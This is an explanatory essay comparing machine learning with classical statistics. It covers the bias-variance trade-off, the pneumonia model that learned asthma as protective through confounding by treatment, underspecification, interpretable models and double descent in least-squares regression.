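# How Far Machine Learning's Unexpected Outcomes Differ from Classical Statistics

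## Classical statistics and the two views of machine learning

In machine learning, a computer program's behaviour comes from data rather than from rules written by a programmer. A developer chooses the general form of a model, and a computer sets some of its numbers so that the model matches a collection of examples. Statisticians have worked in much this way since the early 1800s, when Gauss and Legendre fitted curves to the orbits of asteroids. But recent models regularly do things that their developers did not expect and cannot explain. Researchers disagree about whether statistics already explains these surprises. Some see them as the familiar problems of fitted models on a larger scale. Others think a large neural network is a different kind of process that happens to share its equations with statistics.

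The disagreement turns on a few ideas from an introductory statistics course.

### Fitting a model and measuring its error

A statistician rarely has data on every case of interest. The full set of cases, such as all the patients a hospital might ever admit, is the population, and the cases the statistician has data on are the sample. A model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. A straight line has two parameters, its slope and its height. Fitting the model means finding the parameter values that minimize its error on the sample. The usual measure of error is the average squared difference between the model's predictions and the data.

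Choosing which formula to fit is harder. The Stanford statistician Bradley Efron, in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* (2020), plots data on 164 male doctors who took a cholesterol-lowering drug, showing the fall in each man's cholesterol against the share of the dose he actually swallowed. A straight line, a cubic curve and an eighth-degree polynomial are all candidates. Extra terms can only reduce the error on the sample, so choosing by that error alone would always favour the most complicated curve. The cubic scored best among the polynomials of degree one to eight on a standard criterion that penalises each added parameter.

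A model's training error is its error on the data used to fit it. Its error on new cases from the same population is what matters in practice. The simplest way to estimate this is to hold back some data as a test set, fit the model to the rest, and count its mistakes on the test set. The generalisation gap is the difference between the training error and the error on new cases. A model with a large gap has usually overfitted, meaning it has matched chance patterns in its training data.

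Test error is a good guide to future error only if the test cases resemble future cases. Efron shows this with data on 102 men, about half with prostate cancer, and the activity of 6,033 genes in each. He split the men at random into two halves and fitted a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to one half. It misclassified one of the 51 men in the other half. He then split the men by identity number, fitted the forest to the earlier ones and tested it on the later ones, and it misclassified 12. Efron suspects that the study's methods changed slightly while it ran. The statistician Andrew Gelman makes the general point in *Bayesian statistics and machine learning* (2023) that machine learning avoids many traditional assumptions but still makes a large one, that the training data are like the test data or that the model can capture any differences.

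### Bias and variance

Why should a more flexible model do worse on new cases? Suppose that a statistician could draw many samples from one population and fit the same kind of model to each. The fitted curves would differ. The distance between their average and the truth is the bias. The scatter of the individual curves around that average is the variance. A new observation also carries noise of its own, which no model can predict. For squared error the three add up exactly:

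expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

To prove this, we write the error as a sum of three pieces (new observation minus truth, truth minus average curve, average curve minus this curve), square it, and average. The cross terms vanish because the noise in a new observation is independent of the sample and the curves' deviations from their average have mean zero.

Suppose, for example, that the true function is y = x², and we have one reading at each of x = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, each with noise of variance 1. A straight line has two parameters, a quadratic has three, and a quartic has five, which is enough to pass through all five readings exactly. With five points, each parameter adds one fifth of the noise variance to the average variance of the fitted values.

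| Curve | Training error | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Expected error on new readings at the same points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 4.2 |
| Quadratic | 0.4 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Quartic | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |

The line underfits because no straight line can follow a parabola, however good the data. The quartic overfits by matching the noise in each reading, so it predicts new readings worse than the quadratic does, despite having zero training error. The gap is modest here because the new readings are taken at the same points as the old ones. At x = 3, one step outside those points, the expected squared error is 5.6 for the quadratic and 252 for the quartic.

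In classical statistics, choosing a class of models usually means trading bias against variance. As the capacity of the class (the range of patterns it can fit) grows, bias falls and variance rises, so an intermediate capacity works best.

### Neural networks

A neural network is a stack of small regressions. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero. Many units side by side form a layer, and each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs. *No Intelligence Without Statistics* (Fokoué, 2025) points out that a network with a single layer has the same structure as logistic regression, the standard tool of medical statistics for yes-or-no outcomes. The weights are the network's parameters, and they start at random values. During training, the computer measures the error on a batch of examples,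 uses calculus to find how a slight change in each weight would affect that error, and shifts every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. This method is called gradient descent, and Cauchy invented it in 1847 for use in astronomy. Developers also train the largest current models this way, repeating the step a great many times. Deep learning is the training of networks with many layers.

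The bias-variance trade-off made such networks look unpromising. In 1992 Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat used it to argue, wrongly, that general-purpose networks would fail at hard perception problems unless people built the important properties in by hand. A network can do better than its parameter count would suggest, even on data that hardly suit it. Efron trained one on prostate data from 51 men, and it had 780,736 parameters according to the software. The network made seven or eight mistakes on the other 51 men, far worse than the random forest but far better than guessing.

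### Breiman's two cultures

Statisticians had been arguing about such methods for years before deep learning took off. In *Statistical Modeling*, Leo Breiman (2001) divided his profession into two cultures. Members of the data modelling culture assume that some random mechanism produced the data, such as a straight line plus noise, then estimate its parameters and draw conclusions from them. The algorithmic modelling culture treats the mechanism as unknown and looks for any function that predicts well on a test set. Breiman put 98% of statisticians in the first culture and 2% in the second. He objected that conclusions drawn from a data model describe the model's mechanism, and are worth little if nature works differently.

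Breiman took this approach in a project for the US Environmental Protection Agency, which wanted to know whether a compound contained chlorine from its mass spectrum, a record of the fragments into which it breaks. Spectra differ in length, which made the standard methods awkward to apply. Breiman built a decision tree from 1,500 possible yes-or-no questions, and it was right about 95% of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. When he described the method to a prominent statistician, the man first asked what the model for the data was, but there was none. Breiman admitted that more accurate methods could be harder to interpret. On one letter-recognition task, a forest of trees cut the error from 12.4% to 3.4%, but he gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and forests an F. He advised getting accuracy first and then trying to understand what produced it.

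Efron objected in a comment printed with Breiman's paper. He granted that black boxes with more adjustable parameters than data points could succeed. But he argued that, unless the trade-off between bias and variance no longer held, they had to do so through some form of biased estimation, which reduces variance by favouring certain answers. Such a bias, he wrote, "has to be lurking somewhere inside the theory". Researchers now use the term inductive bias for whatever makes a method prefer one solution over others that fit equally well. Efron also doubted that prediction was enough. A post office needs only a method that reads handwritten addresses correctly, but a doctor who studies hepatitis wants to know what drives the disease.

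Nineteen years later, Efron conceded that Breiman had been "more prescient than me", since prediction algorithms had taken over much of the field, but he kept some of his doubts. He found several explanations for how methods with far more predictors than cases avoid overfitting, "none of them completely convincing", and compared the state of knowledge to that of estimation before Ronald Fisher supplied a theory of it in the 1920s. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2020), in *Discussion of “Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution” by Bradley Efron*, replied that they saw "more of a continuum" between the old methods and the new.

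### The continuity view and the discontinuity view

That exchange concerned the purpose of statistics as much as the behaviour of its models. The present dispute is more about behaviour.

On the continuity view, the surprises of machine learning are of kinds that statisticians already know and can explain. Wilson (2025) gives this view its fullest recent defence in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. He argues that the best-known oddities of deep networks also appear in models as simple as polynomials, and that decades-old theory accounts for them. He limits this claim to generalisation, meaning why models do well on new cases, and accepts that deep networks are distinctive in other ways, including how they form their own internal representations of data and the range of problems on which one design works. Fokoué goes much further, describing artificial intelligence as applied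 statistics at scale.

On the discontinuity view, deep learning behaves in ways that statistics does not explain, at least at scale. In *The uneasy relationship between deep learning and (classical) statistics*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that the mathematics and code look like ordinary model fitting. But he thinks the resemblance is misleading, and that training a large network is in important ways more like teaching a student a skill, with abilities that appear as resources grow. Physicists often need a new theory when scale changes by several orders of magnitude, and Barak expects the same here, though he claims no full theory and doubts that one exists. Some statisticians lean the same way. *“Rebuilding” Statistics in the Age of AI* (Donoho, Kang and colleagues, 2026) transcribes a 2024 meeting of the profession, where Eric Xing listed the ways in which language models,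 networks trained to predict the next piece of text, depart from statistical custom: they have trillions of parameters, make few assumptions about how the data are distributed, and are trained on a task that is not specific to the exams they later pass.

In *Do Large Language Models (Really) Need Statistical Foundations?*, the statistician Su (2025) combines parts of both views. He considers language models to be statistical models because they depend heavily on data and produce their output partly by chance. But he also expects them to remain black boxes and thinks their steady improvement with size challenges classical learning theory.

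### Two meanings of "classical"

Part of this disagreement is about what "classical statistics" means. Barak uses the term for the subject as it was studied in the past and explained in textbooks, and he adds that many statisticians have moved beyond it. Wilson accepts that description of the textbooks, and cites a standard one which warns that a model with zero training error is overfit and will typically do badly on new cases. But he argues that other statisticians knew better at the time.

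He has good evidence for this. In 1995, David MacKay wrote that Bayesians commonly fitted models with more parameters than data points. A Bayesian statistician starts from a prior, a weighting of the possible solutions before any data come in, and a prior that favours simple solutions can keep a huge model from overfitting. PAC-Bayes bounds, developed in the late 1990s, use a similar idea to guarantee that, with high probability, the error on new cases is at most the training error plus a penalty. The penalty depends on the number of training cases and on how far the fitted solution departs from the preferences set in advance, but not directly on the number of parameters.

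Polynomials show how far apart the two bodies of knowledge could be. Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook applied a Bayesian criterion to polynomials of different orders and reported that it chose one of intermediate order, as the bias-variance trade-off would suggest. Wilson traces this result to a prior that treats all the coefficients alike. With a prior under which higher-order coefficients are likely to be smaller, the criterion can favour a polynomial of arbitrarily high order. Rasmussen and Ghahramani had published a similar result for a related family of curves six years before the textbook. Wilson also compared polynomials on three problems with samples of various sizes. In every case, a 15th-order polynomial regularised with a penalty that rises with the order of the term did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised 15th-order polynomial. These results contradict the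 rule of thumb that more parameters must mean more variance, but not the formula for bias and variance, which is an identity.

Classical statistics here means the textbook practice and theory from before deep learning, chiefly small models chosen by balancing fit against complexity. The wider statistical theory includes the older but less taught work on which Wilson relies. A network that fits noise perfectly and still predicts well contradicts classical statistics but may be consistent with the wider theory, so Barak and Wilson could both be right about that case. Wilson concentrates on models with more parameters than data. Barak sets that subject aside, arguing that deep networks are special because of their absolute size, and points out that the largest language models have had more data than parameters.

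### Three questions for each case

We can learn more about how much machine learning differs from classical statistics by asking three questions about particular surprises than by making general arguments like these, which will not settle the matter.

If an unexpected behaviour in machine learning also occurs in a classical model, such as a regression with a handful of coefficients, then it requires neither depth nor scale, though scale may still make it worse or harder to notice.

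Asking whether existing statistical theory could have predicted a behaviour is a stricter test than asking whether a statistician can explain it afterwards. Geman and his colleagues used respectable theory and forecast the wrong outcome. Other existing theory fits the outcome better, but that counts for less if nobody used it to make the forecast.

The statistical account may show only that some such behaviour is possible, not which behaviour will appear. For example, Efron was probably right in 2001 that a method with more adjustable parameters than data points must owe its success to some bias. But his remark applies equally to a support vector machine, a random forest and a network with 780,736 parameters, and it doesn't indicate which solution each will reach when the data allow several.

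## A hospital risk model that scored asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers, most of them in Pittsburgh, built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home, which costs far less and is usually more comfortable. One model learned to predict a lower risk of death for patients with a history of asthma. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger to someone with pneumonia, so a hospital that followed such a model might have sent home people who needed urgent care. In the model's data, however, patients with asthma did die less often.

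### Eight models of the same patients

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight kinds of model using the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. About 11% of the patients died. From more than 250 variables, medical experts picked 46, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers fitted the models to 9,847 of the patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

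Overall accuracy is a poor measure for this task. A model that predicted survival for everyone would be right about 90% of the time, but doctors who relied on it would send every dying patient home. In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) applied a program that learns if-then rules to the same data. They weighted a death among patients labelled "low risk" more heavily than a needless warning. At a ratio of 30 to 1, the program labelled 1,521 of the test patients low risk, and 15 of them died, which is about the 1% rate the project's doctors wanted. The program's overall accuracy was only 45%, compared with 90% when both mistakes were weighted equally.

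Cooper's group used a similar measure. The researchers took the patients each model rated most likely to survive and counted the deaths among them. Whether they took 10% of the patients or 60%, the models' error rates were within one percentage point of each other. Yet one model was a logistic regression with nine variables and ten parameters, and another was a neural network that used all 46 variables, had about 600 weights and took a day to train. The researchers estimated that they would need at least 27,000 cases, and over two million for some comparisons, to show a reliable difference between their standard logistic regression and the other models.

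The network had a small lead on a different measure, the area under the curve (AUC). AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk score to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so guessing scores 0.5. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the best neural networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients. On a second pneumonia dataset, the networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression scored 0.77. These results made a network the obvious candidate for a clinical trial.

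### The rule and the decision not to use the network

Rich Caruana trained neural networks for the project. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017), he recalls that the rule-learning program produced the asthma rule one night and the team asked the doctors about it at their next meeting. The doctors thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals tended to admit pneumonia patients with asthma at once, often straight to intensive care. These patients probably also paid more attention to their breathing and sought help sooner. The treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

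This was the doctors' informed guess, and the 1997 paper does not mention the rule. But the pattern itself is not in doubt, because Caruana's group found it again when they fitted a newer kind of model to the same records.

Nobody could check directly whether the neural network had learned the same pattern, but the researchers inferred that it had because a less accurate method had found it in the same data. Logistic regression had certainly learned it, but the researchers could see the negative weight on asthma and change it to zero or a positive number. They also knew of ways to repair the network, such as retraining it without the asthma patients. They chose logistic regression because they worried about what else the network might have learned. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually intensive care, the network might have scored pregnancy as protective, and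 no one would have known to look for the error.

The newer model suggests that they were right to worry. It is a generalised additive model, which gives each variable a curve of its own and adds up the results:

log odds of death = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + … + terms for ten pairs of variables

Each f can take any shape, and the researchers can plot, inspect or delete it without disturbing the others. Each extra point in the model's score multiplies the odds of death by about 2.7. The plots showed the asthma effect and also lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana's group suspected that early, aggressive treatment explained these results too. The rule learner had not drawn attention to the lung disease or chest pain effects in the 1990s.

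### Confounding by treatment

Statisticians call this kind of error confounding. The model leaves out a factor, here the treatment, that differs between the groups and also affects the outcome. Confounding can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that 20% of pneumonia patients with asthma would die if untreated and 5% would die in intensive care, while 10% of all other pneumonia patients die. Suppose also that doctors send every patient with asthma to intensive care.

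| Invented example | Patients | Deaths in the records | Death rate in the records | Death rate without intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 1,000 | 50 | 5% | 20% |
| No asthma | 9,000 | 900 | 10% | 10% |

A logistic regression fitted to these records gives asthma a weight of −0.75, the difference between the log odds at 5% and at 10%. The right weight for deciding whom to send home is +0.81, the difference between the log odds at 20% and at 10%. If a hospital relied on the first weight and sent all the asthma patients home untreated, 200 of them would die instead of 50.

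The reversal can occur even if some asthma patients do not get intensive care. If a share s of asthma patients get it, the group's recorded death rate is 20 − 15s percent, which is below 10% whenever s is more than two thirds.

More data would not fix the problem, since a million records would only measure the 5% more precisely. A test set would not reveal it, because doctors treated the patients in it the same way. The model would fail only when the hospital used it to change who got treatment. Deleting the asthma column is not a safe remedy, since other columns, such as wheezing, contain some of the same information. Caruana recommends keeping such variables in a model that people can read, and then editing their effects.

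Ambrosino's and Cooper's groups both warned in their papers that the data covered only hospital patients. Using the predictions to decide admissions meant assuming that patients with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. The ideal remedy would be to send patients home at random, which Cooper's group rejected as unethical. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) later used data from 2,287 patients, some treated in hospital and some at home. This was an improvement, but doctors still decided where each patient was treated, so confounding could remain.

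This case strongly favours the continuity view. A logistic regression made the same error as the more complex methods, and existing theory predicted that errors of this type could occur, though not which variables they would affect. Someone had to notice the error for asthma, and nobody noticed the one for chest pain until twenty years later.

Whether to keep the asthma effect also depends on what the prediction is for. Caruana points out that an insurer predicting how many of its customers will die should keep it, because the insurer expects doctors to go on treating patients with asthma the same way.

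### Equally good models that disagree

The eight models had similar error rates but often went wrong on different patients, so the choice of model mattered a good deal for some individuals. Cooper's group looked at the half of the test patients that each of five models rated most likely to survive. Of the patients selected by at least one model, 99 died. Only 14 of these had been selected by all five models, and 50 had been selected by just one.

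A regression with two predictors shows how this can happen. Suppose a nurse measures each patient's fever with two thermometers, whose readings x₁ and x₂ (in degrees above normal) are almost always equal. We want to predict some outcome that rises by one unit per degree of fever. Three pairs of coefficients all do the job:

| Coefficients on x₁ and x₂ | Prediction when both read 2 | Prediction when the first reads 2 and the second reads 0 |
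|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 2 | 0 |
| (5, −4) | 2 | 10 |

Any pair of coefficients (a, 1 − a) works, because the prediction is then x₂ + a(x₁ − x₂), and the last term is close to zero while the thermometers agree. We can estimate a only from the small gaps between the readings. If we know that the coefficients sum to one, the variance of the estimate is the noise variance divided by the sum of the squared gaps. With 100 patients, noise of variance 1 and gaps of 0.02 degrees, the standard error is 5, which is too large to distinguish values of a such as 0, 1 and 5. A test set from the same ward has equally small gaps, so it cannot distinguish them either. If one thermometer breaks, the gap grows and the models' predictions diverge.

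Textbooks call this collinearity. In his paper on the two cultures, Breiman named a broader version the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. There are 142,506 ways to choose five predictors from thirty, and many of the resulting regressions may fit almost as well as the best one while giving importance to different predictors.

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2022) found the same problem in large networks. They trained sets of networks that differed only in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The networks in a set scored almost identically on ordinary test images, but their scores varied much more on stress tests, such as pixelated photographs. Networks trained to detect eye disease in retinal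 photographs also scored similarly on images from the types of camera in the training data, but their scores differed on images from a new type. The researchers call the problem underspecification, because the training data and the test score together do not determine which model the developer gets.

One of their examples resembles the pneumonia case. A model that predicted kidney injury from hospital records could use either blood test results or the times when doctors ordered the tests. Both helped on the original test set, but only the results directly reflect the patient's physical condition. Models with similar test scores reacted differently when the researchers altered the timing.

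The thermometers already show that different models can have equal test scores, so I see no need for a new principle here. But the problem is harder to manage in large models. In the regression, a statistician can identify a as the quantity the data leave undetermined and say that predictions will diverge as x₁ − x₂ grows. No one can do this for a network with millions of weights, so developers have to guess which changes might matter and run a stress test for each.

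### Columns, pixels and word fragments

The doctors could object to the asthma rule because the table had a column called asthma. A column means the same thing for every patient, and moving a record one column to the left would put age where blood pressure belongs. Pixels have no such fixed meaning. The middle pixel may show a cat's ear in one photograph and a curtain in the next, and moving a photograph one pixel to the left changes nearly every number in it but leaves the picture the same. Language models read fragments of words, which have a similar problem, since "port" means something different in "airport" than in "portrait".

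A network that works on images or text therefore has to build its own variables. *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, by Termine, Ratti and Facchini, gives an example from psychiatric brain scans. In older methods, researchers measure things they already believe to be relevant, such as cortical thickness, and give those numbers to the model. A convolutional network starts from the pixels. It slides a small grid of weights over the image, computes a weighted sum at each position, and repeats the process on the results. The resulting variables may mean nothing to a brain specialist.

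Columns of data can also be misleading, but people can often work out why. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of zero, because the database used zero for both normal and missing values. Caruana's group noticed this when the curve for heart rate had an odd shape. They also saw the risk jump at age 67 and wondered whether retirement or a change of insurance was responsible.

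Sudden jumps like that suit decision trees, which split patients on one column at a time. In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022) compared trees and neural networks on 45 datasets, using about 10,000 rows or fewer for most tests. Combinations of many trees were more accurate, even after long searches for good network settings. The researchers then altered the data to find out why. Smoothing out the jumps reduced the trees' accuracy more than the networks', while adding useless columns reduced the networks' accuracy more. When they replaced the columns with random mixtures of columns, the networks did better than the trees, because the trees had relied on each column meaning something by itself.

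That result is now partly out of date. *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, published in *Nature* in January 2025 by Hollmann and colleagues, described TabPFN, a network trained on millions of artificial tables. It uses the rows of a new table with known outcomes to predict the others in a single pass, without changing its weights. On tables of up to 10,000 rows, it predicted better in seconds than tree methods did after hours of tuning. Later that year Erickson and colleagues launched TabArena, a benchmark of 51 datasets that they intend to keep up to date. In their first results, pretrained networks such as TabPFN did best on small tables, while boosted trees, which add trees one after another to correct earlier errors, remained strong competitors overall. In November 2025 TabPFN's developers released a version for tables of up to 50,000 rows and reported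 that it beat tuned trees on TabArena. Trees are no longer reliably the best method for tables, though this evidence does not settle the question for tables with millions of rows.

TabPFN partly fits both views. Its training on artificial tables makes it approximate a Bayesian calculation, a familiar statistical method, with the tables serving as the prior. But it is also a large network whose workings are hard to follow. A better predictor would not have solved the hospital's problem, because it would have learned the asthma pattern at least as well.

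### Rudin's case for interpretable models

Many researchers respond to opaque models by building a second, simpler model to explain the first. Cynthia Rudin argues against this in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). If the simpler model always agreed with the original, we could use it instead. If it sometimes disagrees, it is wrong about the original in some cases, and we may not know which.

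Rudin also argues that we don't usually have to give up accuracy to get a readable model, at least when the data have meaningful columns. She reasons that if many models fit about equally well, which is called the Rashomon effect, there is a good chance that at least one is simple. Her best-known example concerns COMPAS, a commercial score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. A list of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests about as accurately as COMPAS did.

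The pneumonia data support her. The additive model had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, and Caruana says it was as accurate as the best of the old neural networks. However, the argument from many models to a simple one only gives a reason to look for a simple model, which on some problems may not exist or may be hard to find.

Being able to read a model also doesn't make it safe. People caught the asthma rule because it contradicted something they already knew, and they might well have accepted an equally misleading rule about blood sodium. Long models are harder to check, and the rule learner's models in Cooper's study had between 90 and 427 rules each. The additive model that Caruana's group applied to hospital readmissions had more than 4,000 terms, and they showed only the six that mattered most for each of three patients.

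Rudin's case is harder to make for data that isn't in tables, such as images. A rule about a single pixel would be explicit but useless. Rudin and her colleagues have built image networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures, so a user can see, for example, that the network matched one bird's head to another. This helps, but the network still learns what counts as similar, and that part is as hard to interpret as before.

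### Whether machine learning can do without theory

The hospital needed doctors to interpret the asthma rule, and it may also have needed them to build the models. Philosophers disagree about how much machine learning depends on knowledge of the subject, which they call theory, and about whether this separates it from older kinds of modelling.

In *The Immortal Science of ML* (2025), the philosopher Mel Andrews argues that machine learning is never free of theory. All learning from examples needs assumptions that the examples do not supply. Andrews cites the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible worlds, weighted equally. A method can do well only by suiting the world we live in. People also bring in theory when they choose a problem, collect data, design a model and judge the results.

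Andrews supports this with two cases. The first is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, which succeeded with extensive biological knowledge built in, including comparisons between related proteins and penalties for impossible chemical bonds. The second is a popular method of mapping gene activity that reduces thousands of measurements per cell to a two-dimensional picture. Its users praised it as data-driven, but when Chari and Pachter tried it on a shape they already knew, the picture hid the shape and showed groups that were not there. Two chosen cases cannot establish a general rule, but the second shows how a method can add assumptions that its users do not notice.

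Termine and colleagues agree that scientists need theory to use a machine learning model, but they argue that building one is "theory-indifferent", meaning it requires no knowledge of the subject. They imagine an engineer who has trained a network to find signs of Alzheimer's disease in brain scans. To detect arthritis in knees, the engineer retrains it on knee scans and perhaps adjusts a few settings for image resolution, without learning anything about knees. They contrast this with a standard model of epidemics, whose equations describe how infection spreads. Economists have used those equations for financial risk, but only after arguing that risk spreads from firm to firm much as a disease does. Termine and colleagues see this difference as an important break between machine learning and other scientific modelling.

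The no free lunch theorems do not refute the claim that theory is unnecessary. They require some assumption, but a general one is enough, such as that neighbouring pixels tend to belong together, which works equally well for images of brains and knees. AlphaFold does not refute the claim either, because theory can be helpful without being necessary.

Termine and colleagues are less convincing when they claim that machine learning breaks with older modelling. Logistic regression moves between subjects just as easily as machine learning does, and the same formula is used for deaths from pneumonia and defaults on loans. They reply that in traditional regression an expert helps to fit the parameters, while in machine learning an algorithm does it. But least squares has been a mechanical procedure since Gauss and Legendre. The real contrast is between models that describe a mechanism and models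 that only fit data, and statisticians used both long before deep learning.

The pneumonia network partly supports both sides. Cooper's group used a typical learning rate and decided how long to train the network by testing it on held-back patients, and neither choice required medical knowledge. But medical experts had already chosen the 46 variables and excluded patients with HIV, whose pneumonia has different causes. Much of the disagreement between Andrews and Termine and colleagues is about where model-building starts. Andrews counts the experts' work as part of the method, while Termine and colleagues count it as preparing the data, and say that theory "infects" the model through it.

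Termine and colleagues define good performance in a footnote as accuracy on cases from the same distribution as the training data. The pneumonia network met that standard, but it had been trained only on hospitalized patients and was meant to help decide whether to send someone home.

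## Regression with more coefficients than observations

The two thermometers on the hospital ward almost always agreed, so we could not tell from the data how much weight each deserved. A regression with more coefficients than observations has a worse form of this problem, even if its predictors are unrelated. Classical statisticians warn against such models because they can match every observation exactly, including the noise. Yet as a statistician adds coefficients, the error on new cases may fall, rise to a peak when the model has just enough coefficients to fit the data perfectly, and then fall again. This pattern, called double descent, became famous through neural networks, but it also occurs in least squares, where we can calculate the whole curve.

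### Infinitely many perfect fits

Suppose a regression has n observations and p coefficients. A perfect fit must satisfy n equations, one for each observation, in p unknowns. If p is smaller than n, there is usually no perfect fit, and least squares finds the closest fit. If p equals n, there is usually exactly one perfect fit. If p is larger than n, there are infinitely many, because we can change the coefficients in p − n independent ways without affecting any of the n predictions.

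One observation and two coefficients are enough to show this. If the predictors are 1 and 2 and the outcome is 5, any coefficients with b₁ + 2b₂ = 5 fit perfectly. Examples are (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 3), and their sums of squares are 25, 10, 5 and 10. The minimum-norm solution is the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squares, which here is (1, 2). In general, if X is the table of predictors with one row per observation and y is the list of outcomes, the solution is

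b = Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹y

A statistician can arrive at this solution without deliberately choosing it, by running gradient descent with all coefficients starting at zero. In this example, every step changes the coefficients by some multiple of (1, 2), so they move along the line from (0, 0) through (1, 2) and stop when they fit the data perfectly. *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) proves that the same thing happens with any number of observations if the steps are small enough. Efron expected to find a bias in any method that succeeds with so many parameters, and here it comes from the starting point and the way the algorithm updates the coefficients.

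The minimum-norm solution fits the data no better than the others. If we preferred the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, we would choose (0, 2.5). Recording a predictor in different units can also change the minimum-norm solution's predictions, which never happens in ordinary least squares with fewer coefficients than observations. For two thermometers that always agree, the minimum-norm solution gives each a weight of one half. That seems sensible, but only because of what we already know about thermometers.

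### The error on each side of the peak

Hastie and colleagues derived the error of the minimum-norm solution for large samples. In the simplest case the predictors are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. Let g = p/n be the number of coefficients per observation, s the variance of the noise, and r the strength of the signal, meaning the sum of the squared true coefficients. The excess error is the expected squared error on new cases beyond the unavoidable s. It approaches

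s·g/(1 − g) when g is below 1

r(1 − 1/g) + s/(g − 1) when g is above 1

The term with r is squared bias and the terms with s are variance. With s = 1 and r = 5, the formulas give these values:

| Coefficients per observation (g) | Bias² | Variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 |

Setting every coefficient to zero would give an excess error of 5, so the models closest to the peak are worse than no model.

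The bias appears because the minimum-norm coefficients are a weighted sum of the n rows of X, so they can capture only the part of the true coefficients that lies in those n directions out of p. With uncorrelated predictors, this part is on average a fraction n/p of the signal, and the model loses the rest.

The fall in variance is more surprising. With a single observation whose row of predictors is x, a noise value e changes the coefficients by e·x/|x|², where |x|² is the sum of the squared predictors. The squared size of this change is e²/|x|². Since |x|² is about p, the noise adds about s/p to the error, and this amount shrinks as the noise is spread over more coefficients. Near g = 1, the noise can't be spread this way. Some combination of the predictors barely varies across the sample, like the gap between the two thermometers, and a perfect fit needs a very large coefficient on it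 to reproduce the noise.

The table also shows the effect of collecting more data for a fixed model. If a hospital has 1,000 predictors and 500 patients, g is 2. Adding 409 patients lowers g to 1.1 and triples the excess error from 3.5 to 10.5.

### When the second descent goes lower than the first

In this example, the excess error never falls as low in the second descent as in the first. Its minimum beyond the peak is about 3.5, near g = 1.8, and any regression with fewer than about three coefficients for every four observations has a lower excess error. The formulas assume that the model contains every predictor that matters, however small p is, so adding predictors to a small model cannot reduce bias.

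For the error after the peak to fall below the lowest error before it, the extra predictors must carry information that the smaller models lack. This happens, for example, when the smaller models omit relevant predictors. If the predictors are independent, the omitted ones act as additional noise, so we can use the same formulas with the missing signal moved from r to s, and add the missing signal to the result. Suppose the statistician adds predictors roughly in order of importance, so that a share (1 + g)^(−1.5) of the signal is still missing at each g. With s = 1 and r = 5 as before, the lowest excess error is about 4.9 before the peak and 4.3 after it. The larger model predicts better, though neither is much better than setting every coefficient to zero.

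The advantage can be much greater if the predictors are noisy measurements of a few underlying quantities that determine the outcome, at least in part. For example, if a ward has a thousand cheap thermometers, each new one helps average out the errors of the others. Hastie and colleagues found that in such a model the error can keep falling after the peak and reach its lowest value as g grows without limit. They consider this the closest match to the behaviour of neural networks.

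### Ridge regression removes most of the peak

Since 1970, statisticians have had ridge regression as a remedy for unstable coefficients. It minimises the squared error on the sample plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The minimum-norm solution is the limit of ridge regression as λ shrinks to zero, so double descent occurs when a statistician leaves out the penalty.

Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, proved that for uncorrelated Gaussian predictors the best λ is p·s/r, whatever the sample size. With that penalty, more data never increases the expected error. When we recalculate the example with it, the excess error falls from 9 to about 1.6 at g = 0.9 and from 10.5 to about 2.0 at g = 1.1, but stays almost the same at g = 10. In practice nobody knows s or r, but Hastie and colleagues show that choosing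 λ by cross-validation (testing each value on held-back data) works as well as the best penalty in large samples.

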